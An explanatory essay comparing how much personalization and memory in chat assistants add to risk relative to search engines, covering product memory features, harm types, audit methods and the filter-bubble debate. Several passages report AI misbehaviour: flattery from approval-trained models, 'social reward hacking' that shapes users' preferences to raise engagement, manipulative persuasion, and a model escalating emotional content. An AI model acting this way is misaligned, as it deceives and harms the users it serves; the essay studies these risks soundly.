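# How Much Personalization in Chat Assistants Adds to Risk, Compared with Search Engines

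## What personalization is in a search engine and in a chat assistant

Personalization means automatically changing a system's output based on data or inferences about the individual user. Search engines have done this since the 2000s, mostly by showing somewhat different lists of web pages to people in different places or with different search histories. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI started later. They store information from past conversations and can use it when writing new answers. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives.

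Much of the worry about assistants comes from older arguments about search and social media. Critics of those systems warned of the filter bubble, in which algorithms supposedly show people only what fits their existing views. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, list two further criticisms from research on recommendation systems and targeted advertising, that such systems can shape the preferences they are meant to serve and that they can steer people away from their own long-term well-being. It is much less clear whether these criticisms apply to assistants. Public debate also tends to merge the question of whether a chat assistant is riskier than a search engine with the question of whether personalization is the reason. They are separate because an assistant that held no information about anyone could still give confident bad advice.

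### How a search engine tailors its results

A search engine copies existing web pages and builds an index of the words and topics on each one. When someone types a query, the engine finds the pages that match and scores them on signals that are the same for every user, such as how well the text fits the query, how many other sites link to the page and how recent it is. It also uses signals about the person. It ranks local pages higher based on the device's approximate location, and pages in the user's language higher based on the language setting. If the person has signed in and left their history on, earlier searches and clicks can also move some results up or down. Personalization may reorder the list or swap one page for another, but it doesn't change the text of the pages.

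Suppose a hospital pharmacist in Ohio types "should I change jobs?" into a search engine. The engine returns career-advice articles, quizzes, perhaps a forum thread, and some local vacancies. A pharmacist in Manchester would get British salary figures and job boards. If the Ohio pharmacist has often visited one careers site, that site may rank a little higher. But the pharmacist's mortgage, night shifts and quarrel with a manager have little effect on the ranking unless the pharmacist includes them in the search or has searched for them before, and even then they only influence which articles appear. The articles are written for a general readership, and everyone who opens one reads the same text.

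### How an assistant tailors its answer

A chat assistant can write the answer from scratch. Its model produces the text a small piece at a time, computing each piece from everything in its context, which is the text the model receives before and during the answer. Consumer products generally use the same underlying model for every customer, so personalization mostly depends on what the company's software adds to the context besides the question. Researchers have also tried adjusting the model itself to users' preferences, and Akbulut and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred the results to those from putting personal details in the context.

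An assistant's context can include several kinds of personal text. Custom instructions are text the user writes about themselves or about how the assistant should respond. Saved memories are short notes from earlier conversations, such as that the user is vegetarian. A summary of past chats is broader and serves as a user profile, which is a summary of a person's traits, interests or circumstances that the system receives when it answers. The context can also include material from connected accounts, such as an email or a calendar entry. In the comparison with search, "memory" means information from past conversations that an assistant keeps and uses in later ones.

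The way ChatGPT stores and uses personal context has changed over time. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison (2025) reported in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of the user's previous conversations, updated it often, and inserted it into the context at the start of every new chat. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of its current design, describes a background process that reads across many conversations and revises the stored information as time passes, so that "you're going to Singapore in July" becomes "you went to Singapore" after the trip. The software looks for relevant personal context when that is likely to improve an answer, and it does not search the whole history each time.

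Now suppose the pharmacist asks ChatGPT the same question, after some months of complaining to it about night shifts, the mortgage and the manager. With memory off, the model receives only the question and will probably give general considerations, much like the careers article, and ask a few questions. With memory on, the software can add the stored details to the question. The answer may then open with the night shifts, treat the mortgage as a reason not to resign before finding another job, and say whether leaving looks sensible. A follow-up question can lead to vacancies. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users in the United States have been able to get live listings from Indeed, Upwork and other sources since June 2026, with results personalized by their experience, skills and goals.

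OpenAI published real pairs of this kind to promote the June system. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory suggested the standard tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and Little India. With memory, it planned the trip around wildlife photography and strong air conditioning, advised against the resort island of Sentosa, and suggested avoiding food halls on the first evening because it had a record that the user disliked cramped solo seating. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show memory at its most useful. In another pair, a user back home in California asked for take-out, and the older design listed all-night restaurants in Singapore because the stored location was out of date.

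A chat assistant can also use personal details where the user didn't ask for them. Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked it to put the dog in a pelican costume. The picture it returned included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where Willison lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT cited his earlier mentions of the town. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, but the sign is hard to explain otherwise. A sign in a picture is easy to spot and remove, but the pharmacist is much less likely to notice if three angry messages from last spring tilt a paragraph of career advice towards resigning. OpenAI now lists sources under some personalized answers, and warns that the list may leave out some of what shaped the response.

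### What the main assistants remember, and by default

OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024, and they depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. A year later ChatGPT began to draw on past chats in general. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) announced memory for one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, along with more personalization across Facebook and Instagram. By the autumn of 2026 all four large assistants could carry personal information from one conversation to the next, though they differed in where the information came from and how much the user had to do to start or stop this.

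The table is based on help pages from OpenAI (*Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026), Anthropic (*Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of November 2026), and Google and Meta (both as of March 2026). The entry on ChatGPT's defaults comes from press reports.

| Assistant | What can shape an answer | What happens if the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files, connected apps such as Gmail | Memory of past chats came on automatically outside Europe in 2025; apps need connecting |
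| Claude | Memories sorted by topic; past chats, which paying users can have it search | Memory is on for individual plans; sensitive topics stay out |
| Gemini | Past Gemini chats, user instructions, and data from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube | Google apps stay unconnected until the user opts in |
| Meta AI | Details from chats; location, age, gender and interests drawn from activity on Meta's products | Meta AI saves some details on its own and uses profile and activity data |

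ChatGPT's default is the hardest to establish, because OpenAI's help article lists the controls but gives no general default for personal accounts. When memory of past chats reached free users in June 2025, The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI switched it on for anyone who already had memory enabled, except in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where users saw a prompt first. BGR described saved memories as on by default outside Europe. In May 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personal, starting with paying users on the web. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) suggested that this could increase people's reliance on the product and its access to their lives. The June memory system then went to subscribers in the United States, with free accounts to follow within weeks.

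Anthropic also has memory on for individual accounts, including free ones, but by default Claude does not store topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity. It does not store some other items, including immigration status and criminal history, even if the user asks it to. OpenAI warns in its article that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. If the pharmacist had mentioned treatment for depression, ChatGPT could bring that into the career advice months later, while Claude on its default settings should not.

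Google already has a lot of data it can use to personalize its assistant. Its Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini combine a person's email, photos, search history and YouTube history, so a user can ask what they searched for last month. Engadget's *Gemini can now pull context the rest of your Google apps* reported at launch that the feature was off by default. As of March 2026, Google limited it to adults in the United States with a paid AI plan and Gemini set to English. Once a user opts in, each new chat starts with the feature on.

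Meta AI's personalization depends less on users' choices. The assistant can save a relevant detail without being told to, and Meta also gives it age, gender and interests inferred from what people view and click on its other services. RetailWire relayed a TechCrunch report that users had no way to opt out of this cross-platform use of their data. In some regions, Meta also uses conversations with the assistant to personalize content and ads on those services.

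### Memory inside web search

Chat assistants now search the web too, so the two kinds of system overlap. When ChatGPT searches, it first turns the user's message into a query, and it can use stored memories to write that query. Goodwin's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* reported this change in April 2025 and included an example from OpenAI. If a user whose memories include being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants they would like, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI's current help article confirms that memory may still refine searches this way.

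Drawing on memory, the assistant could turn the pharmacist's question into a query about hospital pharmacist salaries in Ohio, or about pharmacy jobs without night shifts. The results could then differ from another user's even if the search provider personalizes nothing, because the personal details are already in the query. Memory may also affect which results the model mentions and how it interprets them. A study that compared only the rankings for an identical query would miss both effects.

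Google has been combining the two, starting from search. In January 2026 it began letting subscribers opt in to Personal Intelligence in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that writes conversational answers, so that those answers can draw on their Gmail and photos. For this comparison, AI Mode counts as a chat assistant, and "search engine" means the older product, a ranked list of links to pages that other people wrote.

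### Two kinds of harm

Individualized harm is harm to one user that results from how the output was fitted to that user. It can happen without anyone intending it. If ChatGPT has stored the pharmacist's complaints from one bad month, and its answer in November relies on them although the manager has since left, the pharmacist may resign because of outdated information. A colleague who asked the same question from a new account would have avoided this mistake. Search engines can also cause this kind of harm, for instance by repeatedly ranking a site with poor advice higher because of a person's history, but they have fewer personal details to use and cannot work them into the wording.

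Targeted manipulation means steering a particular person by exploiting what is known about them, in someone else's interest and without their understanding. For example, a recruitment firm could arrange for the assistant to bring up the pharmacist's resentment of the manager whenever the conversation touched on work, because people who resign become the firm's clients. This would be manipulation even if the advice turned out well for the pharmacist. A wrong answer from stale memory would not be manipulation, however much damage it did. The distinction matters for remedies, since better memory would reduce the harm from such errors but could make manipulation more effective.

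### Measuring what personalization adds

Personalization's contribution to risk is the difference in risk between a system that uses personal data and the same system without it. Measuring this in chat means comparing an assistant's answers to the same question with and without the user's memories and profile, and in search it means comparing results with and without the user's location, login and history. The two products can then be compared by whether this difference is larger in chat than in search. Comparing a personalized assistant directly with a personalized search engine would not isolate the effect of personalization, because the products differ in many other ways. The assistant gives one answer instead of ten links, writes in a conversational voice, and may sound as sure when it is wrong as when it is right.

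As a hypothetical example of the difference, suppose researchers could count how many of every 1,000 people who ask whether to change jobs make a seriously bad decision because of what they read.

| Invented figures, people harmed per 1,000 | Without personal data | With personal data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Chat assistant | 40 | 43 | 3 |

On these figures, chat is much riskier than search, harming 43 people compared with 11. But 30 of the 32 additional harms would remain if neither system used personal data, since chat would still harm 40 people and search 10. Personalization accounts for the other two because it adds three harms in chat and one in search. Whatever the numbers, the total difference between the products equals the difference between their unpersonalized versions plus the difference in the harm personalization adds to each. In this invented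 world, a regulator who banned memory would prevent three of the 43 harms in chat. Working on the assistant's overconfidence would be a better use of the effort.

Changing one row would reverse the advice. If the plain assistant harmed 12 people and the personalized one 30, chat would harm 19 more people than search, and 17 of those would be due to personalization. The gap could also be negative. An assistant that remembers the mortgage might talk some people out of resigning rashly, in which case turning memory off would do harm.

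In the first set of figures, personalization adds three harms in chat and one in search, so the absolute increase is three times as large in chat. The relative increase is smaller in chat, because three is 7.5 percent of 40 and one is 10 percent of 10. Two people could therefore quote the same data and disagree about which product personalization makes worse. The absolute count seems better for a question about added risk, since it tracks how many people get hurt, but anyone claiming "more" or "less" ought to specify whether the comparison is absolute or relative.

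Researchers can measure the chat gap directly. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a language model once a day for five days, and randomly assigned them to one of three versions. One version kept nothing between sessions, one received summaries of the person's earlier sessions, and one received a profile written from an intake questionnaire. Several of the changes over the five days, including how close people felt to the AI, came mainly from repeated use rather than from personalization, although the personalized versions did affect how people sought advice and shared information. This resembles the first invented table, in which most of the effect comes from the assistant itself. The trial did not include a search engine, so it can't show how the chat gap compares with the gap for search. It also mostly measured attitudes and behaviour during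 the study, rather than bad decisions in people's lives.

A version "without personal data" can still receive some during a chat, because people tell the assistant about themselves. Even the model without long-term memory in the trial could respond to what a participant had said ten minutes earlier. A workable comparison keeps the typed words identical and removes only the information the system adds from other sources. The products offer imperfect ways to do this. Gemini has a button that regenerates a response without personalization, Claude users can turn memory off for a single chat, and ChatGPT's temporary chats ignore memory and custom instructions unless the user chooses otherwise. However, OpenAI may still make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, and if a Gemini user switches Personal Intelligence off midway, the earlier part of the chat stays in the context.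 Search has the same difficulty, because signing out removes the account history but the engine can still use location and language.

Outputs also vary because of noise, the differences that would appear even if the same user asked twice. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and search rankings shift from hour to hour. An audit, which measures a system's behaviour from outside without access to its code, therefore has to repeat its questions and check that the personalized and plain versions differ by more than the plain version differs from itself. Even a clear difference in output does not necessarily mean a difference in harm. Two answers to the pharmacist may be worded very differently but both recommend waiting until spring, or they may be nearly identical except that only one recommends resigning.

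An average can also hide individualized harm completely. If memory kept 20 people in 1,000 from making a bad decision and led 20 others to make one, the measured gap would be zero, even though the second 20 were harmed because of what the assistant had stored about them. Researchers would find that harm only by checking whether the effect differed between kinds of users.

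## Three views of how much personalization adds to the risk

People who study chat assistants disagree about how much of the harm comes from personal data. Some believe that an assistant with a memory is far more dangerous than the same assistant without one, because it can use what people confide in it. Sceptics reply that critics predicted similar harm from personalized search and social media, and that researchers who looked for it found little. Others think that chat is dangerous, but that most of the danger is present on a user's first day, before the assistant has stored anything.

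The invented figures for the pharmacist's question illustrate the difference between these views. Someone who blames memory expects personal data to increase the number of people harmed substantially, such as from 12 to 30. Someone who blames the chat format expects more harm even without personal data and a smaller increase with it, such as from 40 to 43. Someone who doubts that personalization adds much risk also expects a small difference, in both chat and search, but may have no opinion on how dangerous the assistant is without personal data.

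### Memory multiplies the risk to each user

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), written before ChatGPT had memory, lists possible benefits and risks of personalized language models and pairs many of the risks with benefits. An assistant that anticipates what someone needs is more useful, but people may come to depend on it for the same reason. One that seems to understand them offers company, but it may also draw out secrets or encourage an unhealthy attachment. Some of the harm would therefore come from effective personalization. The paper also warns of profiling, in which the system fills gaps in its information about someone with assumptions about similar people.

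Another item on their list, the reinforcement of existing biases, comes from research on recommendation systems. People can rate only what the system has shown them, the system adjusts to those ratings, and its next output looks more like the last. Kirk and colleagues expected language models to add to this effect, because models trained on human approval already tend to repeat a user's opinions. If the pharmacist rated sympathetic answers highly after every bad shift, the assistant might learn to sympathize and less often give reasons for staying in the job. Much of the list relies on similar analogies with older technologies, and Kirk and colleagues called it a first version that would need revising.

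Two years later, Kirk and a partly different team explained more fully why people confide in a chatbot and not in a search engine. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) draws two conditions from older research on how people treat computers. The machine has to give social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and people have to see it as the source of a message rather than a channel to somebody else. A phone fails the second condition however many hours people spend on it. On this account, stored data alone does not create closeness. A recommendation feed may hold a lot of information about its users, but most of them don't feel they have a relationship with it.

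Memory adds the sense that a relationship is continuing. Kirk and colleagues took three features from the psychology of human relationships: past exchanges affect later ones, the relationship would lose its character with a different partner, and each side's behaviour affects the other. An assistant that starts afresh every time offers little of this, but one that brings up the pharmacist's March quarrel in June offers some continuity. The pharmacist would have to tell a rival product the whole story again.

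Closeness matters because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. Kirk and colleagues also argue that people's preferences shift during a long relationship, so a company can't judge an assistant just by whether its users like it. They call the danger social reward hacking, in which an AI system uses social cues to shape what a person wants or believes in a way that improves a short-term measure, such as ratings or conversation length, but damages the person's long-term well-being. They think this may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because there is then no attacker to guard against. Such harm would be individualized, but it wouldn't be targeted manipulation unless someone exploited the process for their own ends.

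*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on persuasion. It separates rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to impair someone's decisions. It gives three reasons to think generative AI changes the risk. A chatbot, unlike a careers article, can adjust its approach after each reply. Over a long exchange, it can move someone in steps too small to notice. Humans do not review the vast number of conversations, so nobody else may see what happened. Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind* (2026), an essay on the same danger, calls for rules against agents that form a closed loop around a person to talk them into something they never asked for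 help with.

None of the three reasons depends on stored data. With memory off, an assistant can still adjust to the last thing someone typed and keep doing so for an hour. Memory would let the small steps go on for months and give the assistant more information about the person from the first message, but most of this argument is about chat itself.

Miranda Bogen makes the most direct case against memory itself. She runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties organization, and once worked on AI policy at Meta. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, she accepts that AI may not be social media but thinks adding memory to it could have even more far-reaching effects, particularly when assistants also act on people's behalf. One reason is that a general-purpose assistant combines information that people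 used to keep apart. Someone may use it to write work emails, interpret a blood test and plan a budget, and then ask which careers would suit them. They might not want the blood test to affect that answer, and would have trouble telling whether it had. Bogen also imagines a personal agent with access to all this information negotiating with life insurers.

She thinks companies have strong commercial reasons to collect more. Language models work in fairly similar ways, so customers can easily switch between them, and a company's personal knowledge of its customers gives them a reason to stay. This applies even to companies that sell no advertising. Sampson and Bogen (2025) add in *It's (Getting) Personal* that a firm that relies on subscriptions still has to make its product feel useful every month, which often requires detailed knowledge of its users.

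Where companies do sell advertising, Sampson and Bogen expect the distinction between contextual and behavioural advertisements to blur. A contextual advertisement matches the page, such as one for uniforms beside an article about nursing, while a behavioural advertisement matches the reader's history. If an assistant uses the reader's history to write the page, an advertisement that matches the page will also match the history.

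They also predict that personalization will almost certainly reinforce stereotypes. In one hypothetical example, an assistant helpfully simplifies its explanations for someone who isn't fluent in English, but then also suggests a narrower range of professions. Researchers could test for this by changing one line of a user profile and comparing the suggestions.

Finally, Bogen worries that outsiders may never learn of the harm. Safety testers usually examine a model by itself, but she expects harm to come from the model combined with what it has stored about a person. Researchers already struggle to study personalized feeds. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers studying its personalized advertising, saying they had violated users' privacy, which they disputed. Private conversations would be even harder to study. If she is right, a lack of documented harm is weak evidence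 of safety. But the same lack of access leaves her side with little direct evidence, so they have to take many of their examples from social media, where the sceptics think they have already won the argument.

### Fears about personalization have a poor record

In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the American activist and technology entrepreneur Eli Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". Both were educated, left-leaning white women in the northeastern United States, but one saw news about the spill and the other saw investment information about the company. Pariser opened his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* with this story. In an extract that Outlook Business published as *Cause for Concern*, he described the new filters as prediction engines that form a theory of who each user is, based on what that user and similar people have done, and so build a separate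 universe of information for each person.

Pariser thought three things about the filter bubble were new. Each person was alone in it, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. People couldn't see it, because Google didn't tell them what it assumed about them. And they hadn't chosen it, unlike people who watch Fox News or read *The Nation*.

Politicians and journalists took up the idea, and Barack Obama warned about bubbles in his farewell speech as president. But Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thought by 2019 that the evidence had gone against it. In *Filter bubble* (2019), he complained that Pariser had never clearly defined the term, so researchers had to supply their own definitions and could not easily compare their results. For search, where the idea began, he cited three studies from 2018 which found that people with different interests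 and politics saw substantially overlapping results.

Bruns made a different argument about social media, concluding that the filter that matters is how people interpret what they read. People join Facebook for family, sport and hobbies as well as politics, so they run into political posts from contacts who don't share their views. Even committed partisans often read the mainstream press, if only to learn what their opponents are thinking. They see the same stories as everyone else but interpret them differently.

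Bruns called the fear a moral panic like those that had met almost every major new communication technology. He suggested that it benefited established media, which could claim that only professional editors keep people properly informed, and politicians, who could blame algorithms for the voters they had lost. In an abstract on his website, snurb.info, he described search and social platforms as a convenient "technological scapegoat" for problems that people had caused. Journalists also began to agree. Platformer's *Three social media narratives we can probably retire* reported on a research review with the message that it was time to relax about filter bubbles. A reviewer of Bruns's book in LSE Business Review was more cautious, welcoming it as a counterbalance but concluding that the truth was somewhere in the middle.

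A sceptic can see the same sequence starting again with assistants. Pariser offered a striking anecdote, a plausible mechanism and a commercial motive for it, but he had not measured how often such cases occurred. Willison's picture of a dog with a sign for Half Moon Bay is a similar anecdote. Some warnings about assistants also rely on the older claims. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues cited polarized feeds and echo chambers as a lesson for language models, and Bogen writes that video recommendations led people towards increasingly extreme ideas. Readers who accept Bruns's account will discount those parts of the argument.

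The idea of the filter bubble has come back as the "filter bubble of one." Johnson, in *We Don't Have to Build the Filter Bubble of One*, recounts a conversation with Angelica Quicksey, managing director of New_Public, an organization that works on healthier online spaces. Quicksey fears that people will move from feeds to chat agents and end up in information worlds they share with nobody. Johnson remarks that the old filter bubble at least had other people in it, but Pariser's first complaint about that bubble in 2011 was that each person was alone in it. Pariser is now co-director of New_Public, according to Semafor's *Eli Pariser on the end of the feed* (2026).

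Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) linked chatbot memory to concerns about filter bubbles, but noted that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news and news sources an assistant presents.

Sceptics can make a similar argument against critics' fear that personal data will make messages much more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study of political persuasion in which personal data added little compared with the choice of model, the training method or the rhetorical strategy. They also cite a study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles did clearly better than generic ones.

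Bruns wrote his article three years before ChatGPT appeared, and it does not discuss assistants. Some of his reasoning does not apply well to them. He defined a filter bubble as a group of people who prefer to communicate with each other and exclude outsiders, which cannot describe one person talking to a machine. He also argued that the presence of other people with other interests protected Facebook users, but there are no other people in a private chat.

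The search results may also have overlapped because Google chose to personalize them only lightly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a different choice in remarks from August 2025 that Columbia Journalism Review quoted. He wanted the product to take a middle position by default but let users push it a long way, so that for someone who asks for a conservative assistant "it should reflect you". Users who ask for a slant have at least chosen their filter bubble, unlike the people Pariser had in mind.

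The critics also addressed only one of several fears, that algorithms cut people off from opposing views and so polarize societies. Bruns agreed that search and social media companies had other faults, and wanted regulators to make them give independent researchers access. His work is a good reason to distrust predictions about assistants when those predictions rely on the filter-bubble idea. It is much less relevant to whether people become dependent on an assistant that remembers them, or whether the assistant stereotypes them.

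### Chat is riskier for everyone, with or without memory

Someone can agree with Bruns about filter bubbles and still think a chat assistant is more dangerous than a search engine. Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey (2025), in *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency*, provide much of the argument for this view in their criticism of AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its links. A page of links lets people see where each claim comes from and makes them decide what to open. A summary replaces the links with a single answer and often moves the sources into a menu that few people click. It also tends to drop words such as "might" and "may". Because the result looks complete, people have less reason to check it, and over time they may get worse at judging sources. Pattison and colleagues say a search engine that works this way becomes an "answer authority".

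Pattison and colleagues do not blame personal data for any of this. One of their fears is that language models could give everyone the same narrow picture, because the models favour majority and English-language viewpoints. This is almost the opposite of a filter bubble. For example, a summary that overstated the demand for hospital pharmacists could mislead every pharmacist who asked about changing jobs. A list of links could mislead many of them too, but some would open another result and find a different figure. They acknowledge that users like direct answers, and they give reasons to expect users to check those answers less carefully, but they do not measure whether this happens.

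Dialogue is another source of risk that needs no memory. Kirk and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is largely a warning about personalized and more autonomous AI, retell the story of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on it for months and must have known it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room, even though ELIZA had no profile of her. Kirk and colleagues also trace flattery in modern models to training that maximizes users' approval. A model trained this way tends to flatter all its users, including new ones.

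In *Personality vs. Personalization in AI Systems*, the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, proposes treating such traits as personality, a separate category from personalization with different uses and risks. An assistant that praises everybody's business plan has a flaw in its personality, in the ordinary sense of the word. If it praises the pharmacist's plan more warmly than a colleague's because it has a record of how badly the pharmacist took criticism last time, the flaw is in its personalization.

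FPF also points out that every language model is personalized in a loose sense, because it responds to what each user types. On that definition, most effects of the chat format would count as personalization. A comparison with identical typed words avoids this problem by counting adjustments within a conversation as part of chat. But personalization and the chat format can still affect each other. If memory makes the pharmacist trust the assistant more, and the pharmacist then types things they would otherwise have kept private, an effect of memory will look like an effect of dialogue. A randomized trial in which people talk freely could detect this, but a comparison of answers to one fixed question would miss it.

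Akbulut and colleagues ran a trial of this kind and found that repeated use mattered more than personalization for several outcomes, although personalization had some effects too. This is the best experimental support for blaming chat itself. Their two-day pilot with 119 people also shows that a fault can call for a remedy unrelated to memory. They saw the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, and they responded by changing the instructions for every version, including the one without personal data.

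### What each view predicts

Several researchers have contributed to more than one side. Canfer Akbulut worked on both the 2024 paper about persuasive AI and the 2026 trial, and Iason Gabriel worked on the trial and the 2025 paper about relationships with AI. Different views can also be right for different people. Memory might add a lot of risk for someone who talks to an assistant every night about a failing marriage, but almost none for someone who asks it for recipes.

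Experiments that turn memory on and off can test whether memory multiplies the risk, but they can't distinguish the sceptics' view from the view that the chat format is to blame, because both predict small effects. Distinguishing between those views would require comparing an assistant with a search engine when neither has any personal data. Most of the predictions in the table are inferred from the arguments, since few of the sources contain forecasts this specific.

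| Point in dispute | If memory multiplies the risk | If the fears are exaggerated | If chat itself is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in outputs | The same question gets substantially different advice for different people, and the differences are larger than in search | Most differences are noise, or reflect obvious things such as location and language | Wording varies, but most people get the same advice, including the same mistakes |
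| Depth of stored data | Harm grows as the assistant stores more, especially on sensitive subjects | Companies store a lot, but little of it changes answers in ways that matter | Deleting the stored data removes little of the risk |
| Persuasion | An assistant with a user profile persuades better than the same assistant without one | Personal data adds little, and people keep interpreting messages in their own way | Assistants can be persuasive, but about equally so with and without a profile |
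| Agreeableness | Sycophancy increases when memory is on | Memory makes no large or consistent difference | Sycophancy is already high in a new account |
| Effects over time | Closeness and dependence grow faster with memory than without it | People adapt, and their other sources of information limit the effect | Closeness and dependence grow with use, at a similar rate with memory on or off |
| Who gains | Companies that hold the data, and advertisers or others who can use it to reach individuals | Targeting brings companies less than they hope, while established media and politicians gain a scapegoat | Companies that control the standard answer, and anyone who can pay or engineer their way into it |

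## How much search results differ from one person to another

The three views differ first on how much a system's output varies from person to person. Researchers have measured this for search engines since 2012, which gives a baseline for judging chat assistants. Most of their audits found that a person's location changes the results more than anything the engine has recorded about their interests. Estimates of the remaining differences vary, partly because some auditors dealt with noise much better than others.

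### How auditors separate personalization from noise

Pariser's two friends may have got different pages when they searched for "BP" for reasons other than what Google knew about them. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017, extending a 2013 conference paper of the same name) lists several reasons why identical searches return different results. Search engines update their indexes constantly, and they run from many data centres whose copies of the index don't quite match. They also test altered rankings on some users to see whether people click more.

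One search can also influence the next. Using an address in Boston, the researchers searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters. The second search returned results about Hawaii as well as the Boston shop. In their tests, this influence disappeared after about ten minutes.

Hannák and colleagues removed as much of this noise as they could and then measured what was left. All their accounts sent the same query at the same moment, to the same data centre, from neighbouring internet addresses, and then waited 11 minutes before the next query. Each experiment also included a control account set up exactly like one of the others, so any difference between the results of these two accounts has to be noise. If the results for an account in another state differ from the control's by more than this noise, the researchers can attribute the extra difference to location.

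They needed a way to say how different two pages are. The Jaccard index measures how many results the pages have in common. If A and B are the sets of results on the two pages, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two results pages is the number of results that appear on both, divided by the number of distinct results across the two. It is 1 if the pages contain the same results and 0 if they share none. The order of the results does not affect it.

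Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of changes that turns one list into the other, where a change means inserting, deleting or substituting a result, or swapping two neighbours. A computer can work it out by starting from the tops of the lists. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i results of one list and the first j of the other. If one of the lists is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. Otherwise d(i, j) is the smallest of these:

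- d(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a result
- d(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts one
- d(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if result i of the first list and result j of the second are different, which substitutes one for the other
- d(i−2, j−2) + 1, which swaps two neighbours and is allowed only if the last two results are the same pair in opposite order

Suppose the pharmacist searches for "should I change jobs?" while two accounts with no history send the same query, and the engine returns only four results to each.

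| Rank | Pharmacist | Control account | Control's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careers guide | Careers guide | Careers guide |
| 2 | Forum thread | Quiz | Quiz |
| 3 | Quiz | Forum thread | Forum thread |
| 4 | Salary table | Job board | Newspaper column |

The pharmacist's page and the control's page share three results and contain five distinct ones, so their Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.6. One swap and one substitution turn the first list into the second, so the edit distance is 2. The twins' pages also have a Jaccard index of 0.6, but their edit distance is 1. Because the twins' pages also differ by one result, the salary table is not evidence of personalization. The changed order of the quiz and the forum thread is the only difference beyond this noise, and auditors would need many more queries to be confident of it.

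The Jaccard index falls quickly as pages diverge. Two pages of ten results score 0.82 if they have nine results in common and 0.67 if they have eight.

### Google and Bing in 2012 and 2013

Hannák and colleagues first measured how much personalization real people were getting. They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person's browser ran 80 searches while the person was signed in. The searches passed through the researchers' server, which sent the same query at the same time from two new accounts. They then checked, rank by rank, how often the person's results differed from a new account's, and subtracted how often the two new accounts' results differed from each other.

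On average, personalization changed 11.7 percent of the results on Google and 15.8 percent on Bing, or between one and two links on a page of ten. The Google figure is a lower bound because the volunteers had to search over an unencrypted connection, and Google turned off some personalization for those searches.

On Google, the most personalized searches included those for shops such as Gap and Home Depot, along with "greece" and "human rights". On Bing, they included "job creation", "tax cuts" and "abortion". Results for factual questions such as "what is gout" hardly varied. The researchers examined the most personalized Google results by hand and found that most of the differences were related to location. People got links to shops near their homes, even though every search reached Google from the researchers' server.

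The researchers tested which facts about a person affected search results by building simulated users that differed in one respect at a time and having each send 120 queries a day. Changing the browser, the operating system, or the age or gender in the account profile made no difference beyond noise. Only signing in and changing the IP address, which identifies an internet connection and roughly where it is, had a measurable effect.

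Signing in to Google changed the order of the results but not which results appeared. In the 2013 paper, results for Google accounts in different states differed by about one result per page, or slightly less, with some reordering (an average Jaccard index of 0.91 and an edit distance of 2.12).

Accounts with 30 days of history got nearly the same results as accounts with none, although the researchers had expected history to matter as well. Some had run searches typical of a particular age group, income bracket or ethnicity, others had also clicked on the matching results, and others had browsed websites where Google could track them. In a simpler test, each of ten accounts searched for news 24 times a day and always clicked on its own assigned outlet, such as Fox News. After a month, the outlets ranked no higher for the accounts that had clicked on them than for one that had never clicked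 on anything. This is some of the strongest early evidence against Pariser's filter bubble argument, which depends on the search engine learning from clicks like these.

When login or location changed a page, it usually changed results well below the top. The first result changed in only 5 percent of these comparisons on Google and 3 percent on Bing, usually by swapping places with the second. At rank seven on Google, the result changed in a third of them.

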